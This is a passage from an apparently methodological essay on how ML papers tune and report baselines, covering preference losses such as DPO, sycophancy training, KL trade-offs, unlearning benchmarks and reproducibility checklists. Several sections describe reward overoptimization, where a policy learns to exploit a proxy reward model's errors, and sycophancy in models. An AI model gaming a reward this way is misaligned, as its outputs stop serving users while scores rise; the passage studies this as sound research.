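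The comparison across betas is better evidence, because both methods got the same seven trials. DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02 and collapsed at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, where it averaged 47.82 and beat DPO's best score. That average is 5.8 points above GAW-PO's result in the main table, and the gain is six times its lead over DPO there. All the methods in that table were evidently far from the best scores possible with this model and dataset.

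Even so, the sweep used GAW-PO's learning rate for both methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with a beta of 0.003, but they never used a learning rate above 1e-6. DPO may collapse at low betas only when the learning rate is high, and a few runs at lower rates would test this.

Dutulescu and colleagues also ran a control experiment that comes closer to isolating the new idea. They gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and left the learning rate and the beta of 0.002 unchanged. This version averaged 45.73, so choosing the weights token by token added about 2.1 points. Roughly halving the penalty on rejected answers was enough to prevent most of the collapse.

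A published recipe is a sound baseline when the new setup is close to the one it came from. Dutulescu and colleagues took their batch size, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule from the OLMo 3 developers' DPO recipe, which the developers had used on the same model with a slightly larger version of the same dataset. Rerunning a recipe is also right when comparing methods at their default settings, provided the researchers run their own method with fixed defaults too.

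### Baselines rebuilt with LoRA

Authors sometimes can't rerun a recipe exactly because they want all the methods to share something the original didn't use. Mytsyk and colleagues wanted to make a model less sycophantic (less likely to change its answer to agree with the user). They trained it using GRPO with a reward that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question and predicts each time how people will answer. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common in the group than predicted.

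They compared this method with three published ones. One fine-tunes the model on examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Another, called pinpoint tuning, trains only the attention heads that cause sycophancy. The third, SMART, searches for good chains of reasoning and trains on them. All the methods started from the same 3B model and used LoRA, the same 800 training questions, and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

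Using LoRA throughout keeps the number of trained weights similar, but the first two baselines did not originally use it. Their published learning rates are therefore a poor guide, since LoRA often needs higher ones. Authors who change how a baseline is trained must choose a new learning rate, and their result depends on how well they choose it.

For their own method, Mytsyk and colleagues took the balance between the two parts of the reward from theory. They also tried five other reward settings and reported those runs. They trained each configuration with one seed.

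The new method cut the share of answers that changed under pressure from 23% to 4%. Mytsyk and colleagues report that it did better than SMART and about as well as the other two baselines. The test had 100 questions, so the 4% rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and a real difference of a few points between the methods could go unnoticed.

The importance of a badly tuned baseline would depend on the claim. The new method's main advantage is that it works without correct answers, while all three baselines train on them. Matching the baselines is enough to support that advantage, and better settings for the supervised baselines would at worst show that training without labels reduces performance. The claim that the new method beats SMART is less secure, because a poorly adapted version of SMART could produce the same result. The baselines did have some advantages, since they were trained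 on every question both with and without the user's opinion, while the new method was trained only on the version with it.

Mytsyk and colleagues also ran GRPO with a reward for correct answers, leaving the other hyperparameters unchanged. The label-free reward matched the correct-answer reward on the true/false questions. This is the study's cleanest comparison because only the reward differed and no published recipe had to be adapted.

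The tests with longer conversations left out the three published methods. Two of them work only on single questions, and extending them would have meant inventing new versions and presenting the results as those of the originals. Leaving a baseline out is better than that, provided the paper reports the omission.

### What retuning costs and how to check it

Retuning is the right choice when authors claim that one training method is better than another and the baseline has no settings known to work in their setup. Kialy and Ben-Artzi retuned their vision baselines, whose published schedules were too long for the comparison. The search can still be unequal, and a retuned baseline can be weaker than the released checkpoint if whoever retunes it makes a mistake that its creators had learned to avoid.

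Authors who say they lack the compute to retune baselines often have enough. A training run in the GAW-PO study took about 40 GPU-hours, so the sweep over beta, with 14 combinations of method and beta, took at least 560. Another 14 runs would have been enough to try two extra learning rates for each of the seven baselines, and would have used about the same compute, at least for baselines that need no more than DPO. Authors with less compute can retune the one or two baselines closest to their method and rerun published recipes for the rest, as long as they state in the table where each score came from.

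Released checkpoints can also help researchers catch mistakes in baselines they train themselves. If someone has already released a DPO model with the same starting point and similar data, researchers can test it and their own DPO model in the same way. If their own model scores several points lower, it probably has bad settings or a bug. The OLMo 3 developers publish their intermediate checkpoints, so Dutulescu and colleagues could have checked their DPO baseline this way without training anything. The released model would have had somewhat more preference data and different settings, so a one-point gap would mean little, but their own sweep suggests that the gap could have been much larger.

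## Hyperparameters that set a trade-off

Some hyperparameters make a model better in one respect and worse in another, so they have no best value until somebody decides how much of one quality to give up for the other. The KL coefficient in PPO and beta in DPO influence how far the model moves from its reference model. In safety training, a coefficient may set the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. In unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model, a coefficient may set the weight of forgetting relative to preserving the abilities the model should keep. By contrast, a very high or very low learning rate usually makes a model worse in every respect, so researchers can look for a good value in between.

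### One curve, two opposite results

Take two invented safety-training methods, P and Q, each with a coefficient for the weight of harmlessness. Helpfulness is the share of ordinary requests that the model answers well, and harmlessness is the share of dangerous requests that it refuses. All the numbers are made up:

| Coefficient in P | Coefficient in Q | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
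| 0.5 | 2 | 82 | 70 |
| 1 | 4 | 78 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 72 | 87 |
| 4 | 16 | 62 | 91 |

The methods differ only in the scale of the coefficient. Researchers who propose P can run both methods with a coefficient of 2 and report that P is safer, by 87 to 70. Those who propose Q can run Q at 8 and P at 0.5 and report the opposite by the same margin. Both results are accurate, and more seeds or test questions would only confirm them.

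Averaging the two scores gives a single best row, but which row depends on the weights. With equal weights, the third row is highest at 79.5. If helpfulness counts twice as much as harmlessness, the second row is highest at 78.7.

### Pareto fronts and matched comparisons

It is fairer to run each method with several coefficients and plot one quality against the other. The points for P and Q would then fall on the same curve, and readers would see that the methods are equally good. Matching the methods on one quality and comparing them on the other takes less compute. When P and Q both refuse 80% of dangerous requests, both have a helpfulness of 78%. Using the same coefficient for both methods would not make them equally harmless, so authors need a few runs to find settings that do.

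One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of its configurations that aren't dominated by any of its others. Suppose P, trained with a poor learning rate, scores 75 on helpfulness and 78 on harmlessness. The configuration in the second row of the table dominates this one, so this one isn't on the front. Researchers can therefore plot all their trials together, whatever hyperparameters they varied, and keep only the front.

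Comparing fronts still favours the method with the larger search, because an extra trial can push a front outwards but never inwards. A lucky evaluation can also put a mediocre configuration on the front. The methods therefore still need similar search budgets, and authors should retest the configurations on the front with new questions.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, used such a plot to support a new term in the loss. To limit DPO's tendency to make even preferred answers less probable, they added

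$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-h(y_w)-\delta\big),$$

where $h(y_w)$ is the log ratio of the preferred answer. The penalty starts when the answer's log probability has fallen by more than the allowance $\delta$. They then plotted each configuration's AlpacaEval 2 win rate against the log probability of the preferred answers.

At the methods' best settings, the new term made little difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding it to DPO raised the win rate from 73.1% to 74.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the win rate from 80.5% to 79.3% on Arena-Hard. But Chen and colleagues report that the term clearly helped among models whose preferred answers had lost only a little probability.

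The plot is less convincing than it looks, for two reasons. First, the published ranges include five values of $\delta$, so the new version of DPO had 80 possible configurations, while plain DPO had 16. Second, the new term directly penalizes the quantity on the horizontal axis. Matching two methods on harmlessness is useful because people want harmless models, but users have little reason to care about the probability of training answers unless it is a proxy for something else, such as stable training.

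### Reward against KL divergence in the DPO paper

In preference optimization, comparisons of this kind date back to the DPO paper, where Rafailov and colleagues argued that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL divergence. They tested this trade-off by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each method did.

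"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" varied the settings that control how far the model moves from the reference model, using KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. The sweep had 22 runs across all the methods. Average reward and KL divergence were measured on test prompts after every 100 training steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

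This is much stronger evidence than one score per method, since no choice of beta or KL target could reverse it. However, the sweep only moved PPO along its curve. A different learning rate or batch size might have raised the whole curve, and Xu and colleagues later found that such changes can matter a great deal for PPO.

The comparison also required knowing the true reward. For summarization and dialogue, the DPO paper reports win rates without the KL divergences, so readers can't tell whether the DPO model that beat PPO on summaries had moved further from the reference model than the PPO model had.

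### Quality can fall as KL divergence grows

When the reward comes from a learned model, answers can get worse as the reward rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

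They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n involves no training, but selecting the best answer still shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

As the KL divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

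$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(u-v\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{PPO: } d\,(u-v\log d).$$

The constants $u$ and $v$ depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d=u/(2v)$ and the second at $d=e^{u/v-1}$. Configurations beyond the peak can't be on the Pareto front of gold score and KL divergence, because the model is further from its reference and writes worse answers than at the peak.

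In most of their PPO runs, Gao and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and a higher coefficient had the same effect as stopping earlier. In that setup, the KL coefficient moved PPO along the curve of gold score against distance but didn't raise the curve. Training for more steps also moves a model along the curve, so two methods with the same coefficient can end up at different points if one trains for longer. Gao and colleagues warn that their result for the KL coefficient may be sensitive to other hyperparameters, which they mostly left at their defaults.

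A gold reward model is only a substitute for human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same design, and its gold model had an accuracy of 75.2% on validation preferences. Experiments like this can show that quality eventually falls, but with human raters it may start to fall at a different KL divergence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven betas each. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the lower betas, which let the model move furthest from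 the reference model, the 6.9B models did best after only a quarter of the training data.

This happens because the preference data don't cover most possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains only two comparisons, both between the first two answers, with each preferred once. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever those two are equally probable relative to the reference model, even if the third has nearly all the probability. Training can therefore shift probability to answers that nobody has rated.

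The same beta led to different KL divergences for different losses and model sizes. IPO moved less far from the reference model than DPO at the same beta, and at 6.9B its win rate hardly fell. The 1B models moved much further than the larger ones. Comparing DPO and IPO at one shared beta therefore means comparing models at different distances from the reference, and one of them may already be past its peak win rate.

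### When two curves cross

A method whose curve is higher everywhere is better for anyone who cares about the two qualities on the plot. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall. Suppose a third invented method, R, is 4 points more helpful than P when both refuse 70% of dangerous requests, and 4 points less helpful when both refuse 87%. A company that requires at least 85% refusals should choose P, and one that accepts 70% should choose R.

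Authors should report roughly where the curves cross and which method leads on each side. To name a single winner, they should fix the required level before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick one at which their own method leads. The average gap between the curves is a poor substitute because it includes settings that nobody would use. If the curves are close together compared with the noise, the crossing point means little.

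Gao and colleagues found a crossing of this kind between best-of-n and PPO. Best-of-n reached a given gold score with far less KL divergence, but PPO reached a higher maximum gold score, so the better method depends on how much KL divergence is acceptable. Among the direct losses, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a length penalty improved DPO's length-corrected win rates but made DPO worse at low KL divergences.

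KL divergence may also be the wrong quantity to match. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how strongly different methods have optimized a model. A change of style unrelated to the reward can raise KL divergence a lot, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence. Many researchers care about KL divergence because a model that has moved far from its starting point may have lost general abilities. They can instead measure those abilities directly, for instance with maths or knowledge questions, and compare methods that have lost equally little.

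### The highest possible curve

Recent papers still compare methods by reward and KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient to compare a new reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO on two datasets, and found curves so similar that the differences looked like noise. The default settings came from earlier tuning of PPO, so the new algorithm might do better with its own hyperparameter search. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rates against KL divergence for their eight losses.

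Such plots show which method is ahead but not how much room for improvement is left. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the highest reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. For a KL coefficient $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Taking logarithms and averaging under each model in turn gives

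$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}-\log Z,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)=\log Z-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

Adding the two equations removes $\log Z$, so the gain in reward is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences.

Researchers can estimate this limit without training anything. They sample answers from the starting model, score each with a reward $r$, and average the rewards, weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. For example, if four sampled answers have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their plain average is 1.5. With a $\beta$ of 1, the weighted average is 2.49, a gain of 0.99 at a KL divergence of 0.44. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the gain is 1.34 and the KL divergence is 0.93. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ traces the whole curve. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually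 enough, though low values of $\beta$ needed more.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with real methods on summarization, using a 1B model, and on safety, using a 7B model. Best-of-n was close to the limit at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO were far below it, even though the researchers had searched extensively and reported the best run of each. This agrees with the earlier finding that PPO needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score.

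The gap may be somewhat smaller than it appears. The points for PPO and GRPO are checkpoints from a single run of each, and runs with other KL coefficients might have done better in parts of the range. The plot also leaves out the extra computation that best-of-n needs. To pick from 1,000 answers, a model has to write all 1,000 for every request. The researchers didn't test DPO, on the grounds that it has no explicit reward model. But a separate reward model can score a DPO model's answers, and those scores would show whether DPO keeps the lead over PPO that it had on film reviews.

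The limit applies to the reward model's score, which may differ from the quality of the answers. If the reward model overrates one answer by a point, that answer becomes $e^{1/\beta}$ times too probable compared with a correctly rated one. At a $\beta$ of 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 0.1 it is about 22,000. This helps explain why quality falls when the KL coefficient is low. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces the damage, but only if their errors cancel out on average. If all the reward models shared a preference for long answers, averaging would not remove it.

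### Choosing the selection metric

Even when only one quality matters, a method has an advantage if its selection metric is the benchmark that later judges it. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the best of 12 trials had an expected score 4.9 points above the average. A method tuned on the benchmark gets all of that gain. If researchers tune a second, equally good method on validation loss, and the two measures are jointly normal, its expected gain is

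$$\rho\times 4.9\text{ points},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between benchmark score and validation loss, with the sign reversed because a lower loss is better. At a correlation of 0.5, the second method gains 2.4 points and loses the comparison by about as much. At zero, it gains nothing from its 12 trials. Unlike the inflation from tuning on test questions, this gap can persist on new questions, because the first method's configuration really does suit the benchmark better.

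The correlation between a preference loss and win rate may be close to zero. Among models of the same size, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and either the training loss or how often the model's implicit reward ranked the preferred answer higher. Validation loss could be somewhat more informative, but the lowest loss doesn't identify the best beta, because the same loss corresponds to different gaps between the two log ratios at different betas. For example, a DPO loss of 0.5 on one pair corresponds to a gap of 4.3 at a beta of 0.1 and a gap of 43 at a beta of 0.01.

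Scoring runs with a reward model instead takes little compute and comes closer to measuring what people want. But if some runs are past the peak that Gao and colleagues found, the run with the highest reward may give poor answers. The risk is greatest when the same reward model also trained the policy, since selection then favours runs that learned to exploit that model's errors. Reusing the model also favours PPO over DPO, because only PPO optimizes it directly. A separate reward model trained on other data is safer, and people can rate answers from the few best configurations before the researchers pick one.

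### Unlearning and the metric that picks the winner

The choice of selection metric can matter a lot in machine unlearning, which developers use to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a model without training a new one from scratch. Stronger unlearning removes more of the material but can damage the model's other abilities.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors. Each method had to make a model forget some of these authors and remember the rest, and each got 27 tuning trials. The researchers selected configurations by measures of forgetting and general usefulness, but ranked the selected configurations by a score that also included privacy. They measured privacy with membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data.

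The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three parts, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for six of the methods and for a reference model that had never seen the material. The last column is the harmonic mean of forgetting and usefulness alone:

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
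| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods and GradDiff last. If the score left out privacy, GradDiff would rank first and SimNPO sixth. A plain average of the scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy would put GradDiff second, because its high scores on the first two would make up for its lack of privacy.

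GradDiff may rank low partly because of how the researchers selected its configuration. The forgetting score keeps rising as a model forgets more, even past the reference model's 0.31, so selecting for a high score can favour configurations that forget too much. A model that forgets too much behaves differently from one that never saw the material, which lowers its privacy score. Another of GradDiff's 27 configurations might have forgotten less and scored much better overall.

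Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the selection because measuring it requires a reference model trained without the material, and a developer who had one would not need unlearning. Their ranking therefore shows how private a model turns out to be in the realistic case where its developers can tune only for forgetting and usefulness. It is weaker evidence of how good each method could be. They acknowledge that both the selection rule and the way of combining scores can change the ranking.

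The privacy measures are also less reliable than most of the others. In a separate test, Dorna and colleagues checked whether each measure distinguished models that had learned the material from models that hadn't, and whether its results stayed stable after further training or compression of the weights. The four membership inference measures distinguished the models well, but their results were among the least stable. SimNPO's lead over RMU is only 0.01, so a small change in these measures could reverse it.

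The separate scores are more useful for choosing between these two methods. SimNPO kept all of the model's usefulness and forgot roughly as much as the reference model, which suits a request to delete personal data. RMU forgot more but lost over a third of the usefulness. A developer removing dangerous knowledge might accept some of that loss, and would want to see RMU's other configurations to learn how much more the model forgets with each further loss of usefulness.

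## What a comparison should report

Readers can spot the errors described so far only if authors report how they tuned each method. The main conferences make authors answer questions about their experiments, but none of the standard checklists has a question about how much tuning each baseline got.

### Four checklists and a missing question

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its 16-question checklist. In the 2026 version, authors state their hyperparameters and how they chose them. They also report the compute for each run, an estimated total, and whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. NeurIPS asks for scripts for the baselines as well as the new method.

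ACL Rolling Review runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing. Under its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, authors should report the results of their tuning runs, including manual ones and searches they stopped early, and name the dataset they tuned on. The compute total they report should cover all experiments. They must make clear whether a score is a mean, a maximum or the result of a single run.

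Joelle Pineau's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) includes reporting the range of hyperparameters, how the best configuration was chosen, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged copying some of its wording. In *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues list 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. They also ask researchers to justify the search range and the choice of baselines.

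| Checklist | Search ranges | Number of runs | Compute for unreported runs | Tuning budget of each baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Not by name | No | Whether there was any | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | Not by name | Not by name | Yes | No |
| *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Yes, with reasons | No | No | No |

Suppose researchers run 60 tuning trials for their new loss and 3 for DPO. They can list the final hyperparameters for both methods, state that they chose them by grid search, and give one total for compute. This report would be accurate and meet NeurIPS's reporting requirements, but readers couldn't tell that the new loss got far more trials than DPO.

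Pineau's list comes closest to closing the gap. Its items apply to all reported results, including baseline scores, so on a strict reading authors would give the hyperparameter range and the number of runs for every baseline. But authors who give one number of runs for the whole paper can also claim to have complied.

Reporting rules in natural language processing used to be more exact. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference had items for the exact number of runs and the bounds for each hyperparameter. A similar list in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) has a separate item for the number of search trials. The current checklist has no such items, but authors who follow its recommendation to report every tuning run would provide the same information.

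### How many authors tune their baselines

Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* summarizes answers from authors at the two conferences. Most of those with experiments said they had tuned their own models, and most said they had also tuned their baselines. A paper typically had about four baselines. Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand. They typically set three to five hyperparameters and used fewer than 50 training runs to explore them.

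These answers probably make practice look better than it was. Only 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied, and those who tuned carefully may have been more willing to reply. An author who tried three learning rates for a baseline could also truthfully say that the baseline was tuned, no matter how much tuning the new method got.

Lee and colleagues read papers instead of asking authors, and found much less tuning. They reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants, 54 from major conferences and journals and 10 influential or recent preprints. Fewer than 30% of the 64 tuned the learning rate. Many of the papers that tuned any hyperparameter reported only the final best result, so Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had covered good settings for each method.

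The two counts don't contradict each other, because an author can tune several settings without tuning the learning rate. They also cover different years and fields. Someone could do a count like Lee's for papers on preference losses without GPUs, by reading the appendices and recording how many DPO configurations each paper tried.

### AlgoPerf, where the organizers run the search

A benchmark can enforce requirements that researchers could ignore in a checklist. Dahl and colleagues introduced AlgoPerf in 2023 to compare training algorithms by how long they take to reach a target score on each of several tasks. It has two rules for tuning.

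Under the external-tuning rule, entrants declare in advance a single search space for all tasks. The benchmark allows a fixed number of trials from that space and counts the best one. Under the self-tuning rule, the algorithm must do any tuning itself during the timed run, so the time it spends searching counts against it.

Both rules penalize entrants for hyperparameters that are hard to set. Entrants who declare a very wide search space waste trials on bad configurations, but if they narrow it, they may miss good values on some tasks. They can still explore privately beforehand, but this helps them less than it helps researchers in a typical paper, because one search space has to work on every task.

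In the competition, Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual learning-rate schedule with an average of past weights, won under self-tuning.

Schedule-Free did badly when Bolatov and colleagues gave seven optimizers equal searches on diffusion models. It came last on three of the four tasks, and on the fourth it beat only Lion, which diverged. AlgoPerf has no diffusion task, so the tasks may explain why the results differ from AlgoPerf's, but the scoring may also matter. On one text task, Schedule-Free had the best score at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500, and the other six passed it only when their learning rates decayed in the last 6,000 steps. Measuring how quickly each optimizer reaches a moderate target could favour Schedule-Free on such a task, while comparing final scores would not.

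An alignment version of AlgoPerf would need a target that a model can't reach by writing longer answers or exploiting the judge's biases. It would also need an organizer with enough compute to run everybody's trials.

### What to report for each method

Until such a benchmark exists, authors have to document the search themselves, separately for each method.

A comparison should list every hyperparameter value tried and explain how the range was chosen. Readers can then spot a baseline whose good settings lay outside the search, such as DPO tuned only with beta values of 0.01 or higher. Reporting only the bounds is too vague, since "0.01 to 0.1" could mean three values or thirty.

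A comparison should report the number of trials and the GPU-hours for each method, so that readers can tell whether the new method got a larger search. Both counts should include exploratory runs, because omitting them hides an advantage for the new method. The comparison should also report the length of each trial. Bolatov and colleagues ran 100 trials per optimizer on two of their tasks, but each trial lasted at most 20% of a full training run and the search stopped poor ones early. The 100 trials therefore used no more compute than 20 full runs. Short trials save a lot of compute, but they can favour settings that learn quickly and finish badly.

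If a paper names the metric it used to select hyperparameters and the questions it used to compute that metric, readers can tell whether it tuned on the test set. It also helps to report the selected configuration's validation score next to its test score, as older language-processing checklists required. If the new method drops by 4 points from validation to test and the baseline drops by 1, luck probably raised the new method's validation score more than the baseline's.

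Authors should report the best hyperparameter values and whether any of them lies at the edge of its range. In a small grid, an edge value is likely even by chance. With three betas and four learning rates, only 2 of the 12 configurations avoid the edges, so if all were equally good, the winner would have an edge value 83% of the time. Authors should therefore also report the scores of the neighbouring configurations, because if the score was still rising towards the edge, the range was too narrow.

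Bolatov and colleagues handled this well. When a winning value lay on the edge of its grid, they widened the grid and searched again. They disclose that ten winning values still lie on an edge, and that the image-task results for Muon and a related optimizer come from the narrower grids.

For the final runs, authors should give the number of seeds and, if possible, the score for each seed. Scores by seed let readers compare methods in pairs. On the molecule task, SOAP had an average perplexity of 2.066 and AdamW 2.072, with a standard deviation of 0.013 for both. If the three seeds of each were independent, the gap would be only about half a standard error. But each seed moved all the optimizers up or down together, and within seeds the gap was more than twice its standard error. (Three pairs are still very few.)

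Rerunning only the top configuration still gives some advantage to a method that had a larger search. Omi and colleagues instead took the configuration at the 95th percentile of each search and trained it with five seeds. In a search of 200 trials, that is roughly the tenth best configuration, and its rank depends less on one lucky run than the top rank does.

Authors should state whether they copied each baseline score, tested a released checkpoint, reran a recipe or tuned the method themselves. Otherwise readers may mistake lightly tuned baselines, like the physics baselines in The Well, for well-tuned ones. Authors should also note which runs were cut off by a time limit. Seven of the 17 runs that Pincha and colleagues selected were still improving when they reached the 12-hour limit, and The Well's published tables don't show which of its baselines were cut off in the same way.

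Authors who use random search can add a tuning curve, which shows whether the ranking depends on the number of trials. If they can't run enough trials for a useful curve, they can publish the settings and score of every trial they ran. The file is small and lets others check most of the items above.

### A worked report

The table below uses made-up numbers to show a report for a hypothetical comparison of a new loss with DPO and KTO. In this example, one training run takes 30 GPU-hours, and the search draws its configurations at random.

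| Item | New loss | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Own search | Own search | Published settings, rerun |
| Learning rates searched | 1e-7 to 3e-6 | 1e-7 to 3e-6 | None |
| Loss coefficient searched | 0.1 to 30 | 0.01 to 0.5 | None |
| Exploratory runs | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Trials in the search | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Final runs, one per seed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPU-hours for all runs | 2,070 | 960 | 150 |
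| Selection metric | Win rate on 500 validation prompts | Win rate on 500 validation prompts | None |
| Best learning rate | 1e-6 | 3e-7 | As published |
| Best coefficient | 1.2 | 0.011 | As published |
| Near an edge? | No | Yes, beta below 0.02 in the four best trials | Not searched |
| Expected best validation score, 6 trials | 43.6 | 43.5 | Not searched |
| Expected best validation score, 24 trials | 46.4 | 44.9 | Not searched |
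| Test score, mean and standard deviation | 45.1 ± 0.8 | 43.6 ± 0.9 | 40.2 ± 0.7 |

An ordinary results table would contain only the last row, where the new loss leads DPO by 1.5 points. That lead is nearly three standard errors if we count only the variation between seeds.

The rest of the report makes that lead much less convincing. DPO's best trials cluster at the lowest betas tested, so untried lower values might have done better. The new loss also had 40 exploratory runs. If those helped as much as 40 more trials, it effectively had 64 trials to DPO's 27. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, that difference would raise the expected best score by about a point. The tuning curves also show that someone running only six trials would do equally well with either loss.

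A few DPO runs at betas from 0.002 to 0.01 could settle the main doubt. Five runs would take 150 GPU-hours, about 5% of what the project has already used.

The 4.9-point lead over KTO is larger but supports a weaker claim. It shows that the new loss, after a hyperparameter search, beats KTO at its published settings on this model, but a tuned KTO might do much better.

A comparison should report compute separately for each method. The project used 3,180 GPU-hours, but that total doesn't show that the new loss got more than twice as much compute as DPO.

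### When a full search costs too much

Many authors will object that they can't run 24 trials per method on a large model, and the objection is fair. Varoquaux thinks the cost of training is the most likely reason for the small searches in his survey. Authors can still do several things that take less compute than a full search.

Authors can tune on a smaller model and carry the settings over to the large one. But the best values may change with model size, and may change more for one method than for another, as with Muon and AdamW. Authors should therefore report the size they tuned at. They can also check the transfer with two extra runs per method on the large model, one at a third of the chosen learning rate and one at three times it. If either run clearly improves the baseline, the baseline's settings did not transfer, and the comparison needs more tuning.

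Authors with only a few trials should spend them on the learning rate first. Lee and colleagues recommend this for LoRA, with the batch size fixed at a small or medium value, because tuning the batch size adds little once the learning rate is right. The order of the steps matters, since the best learning rate rises with the batch size. These are their scores for plain LoRA on maths with Gemma-3-1B:

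| Batch size | Accuracy at 2e-4 (%) | Accuracy at 6.3e-4 (%) | Accuracy at 1.1e-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| 128 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 |

Tuning the learning rate at a batch size of 16 and then training at 128 with the same value lowers the score by about 4 points. If only the baseline is trained this way, the new method gains a convincing but false lead.

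The learning rate isn't always the most important setting. Omi and colleagues found that most of their robot-control and game-playing algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but which ones often changed between datasets. For one algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the sequence length mattered more on several datasets. For preference losses, beta is the obvious second hyperparameter to tune, because its best value differs so much between losses and tasks. Trying four learning rates at one beta, then four other betas at the best learning rate, takes 8 runs per method, while the full grid of four learning rates and five betas takes 20. The shorter search can miss a good combination of the two.

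Groups can also share the work of tuning. Omi and colleagues used their sweeps to derive default settings that carry over to other datasets, and they released the trained models, hyperparameters and scores. A similar archive for preference losses would give researchers a better starting point than the settings in each original paper.

Authors who can do none of this can still make a narrower claim. Their results may be strong enough to support "our loss beats DPO at a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7" but not "our loss beats DPO." NeurIPS tells authors that their claims should match their results and reflect how far those results generalize. Pincha and colleagues, for example, claimed only that the published physics baselines were unreliable as benchmarks, and a small search with one seed was enough to support that claim.

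### Uncounted runs and careless answers

Exploratory runs are hard to count because researchers start many of them, some crash, and the method changes as they work. A workable rule is to count every run whose score somebody looked at before choosing the final settings or the final form of the loss. Researchers can get most of this count from software that logs training runs.

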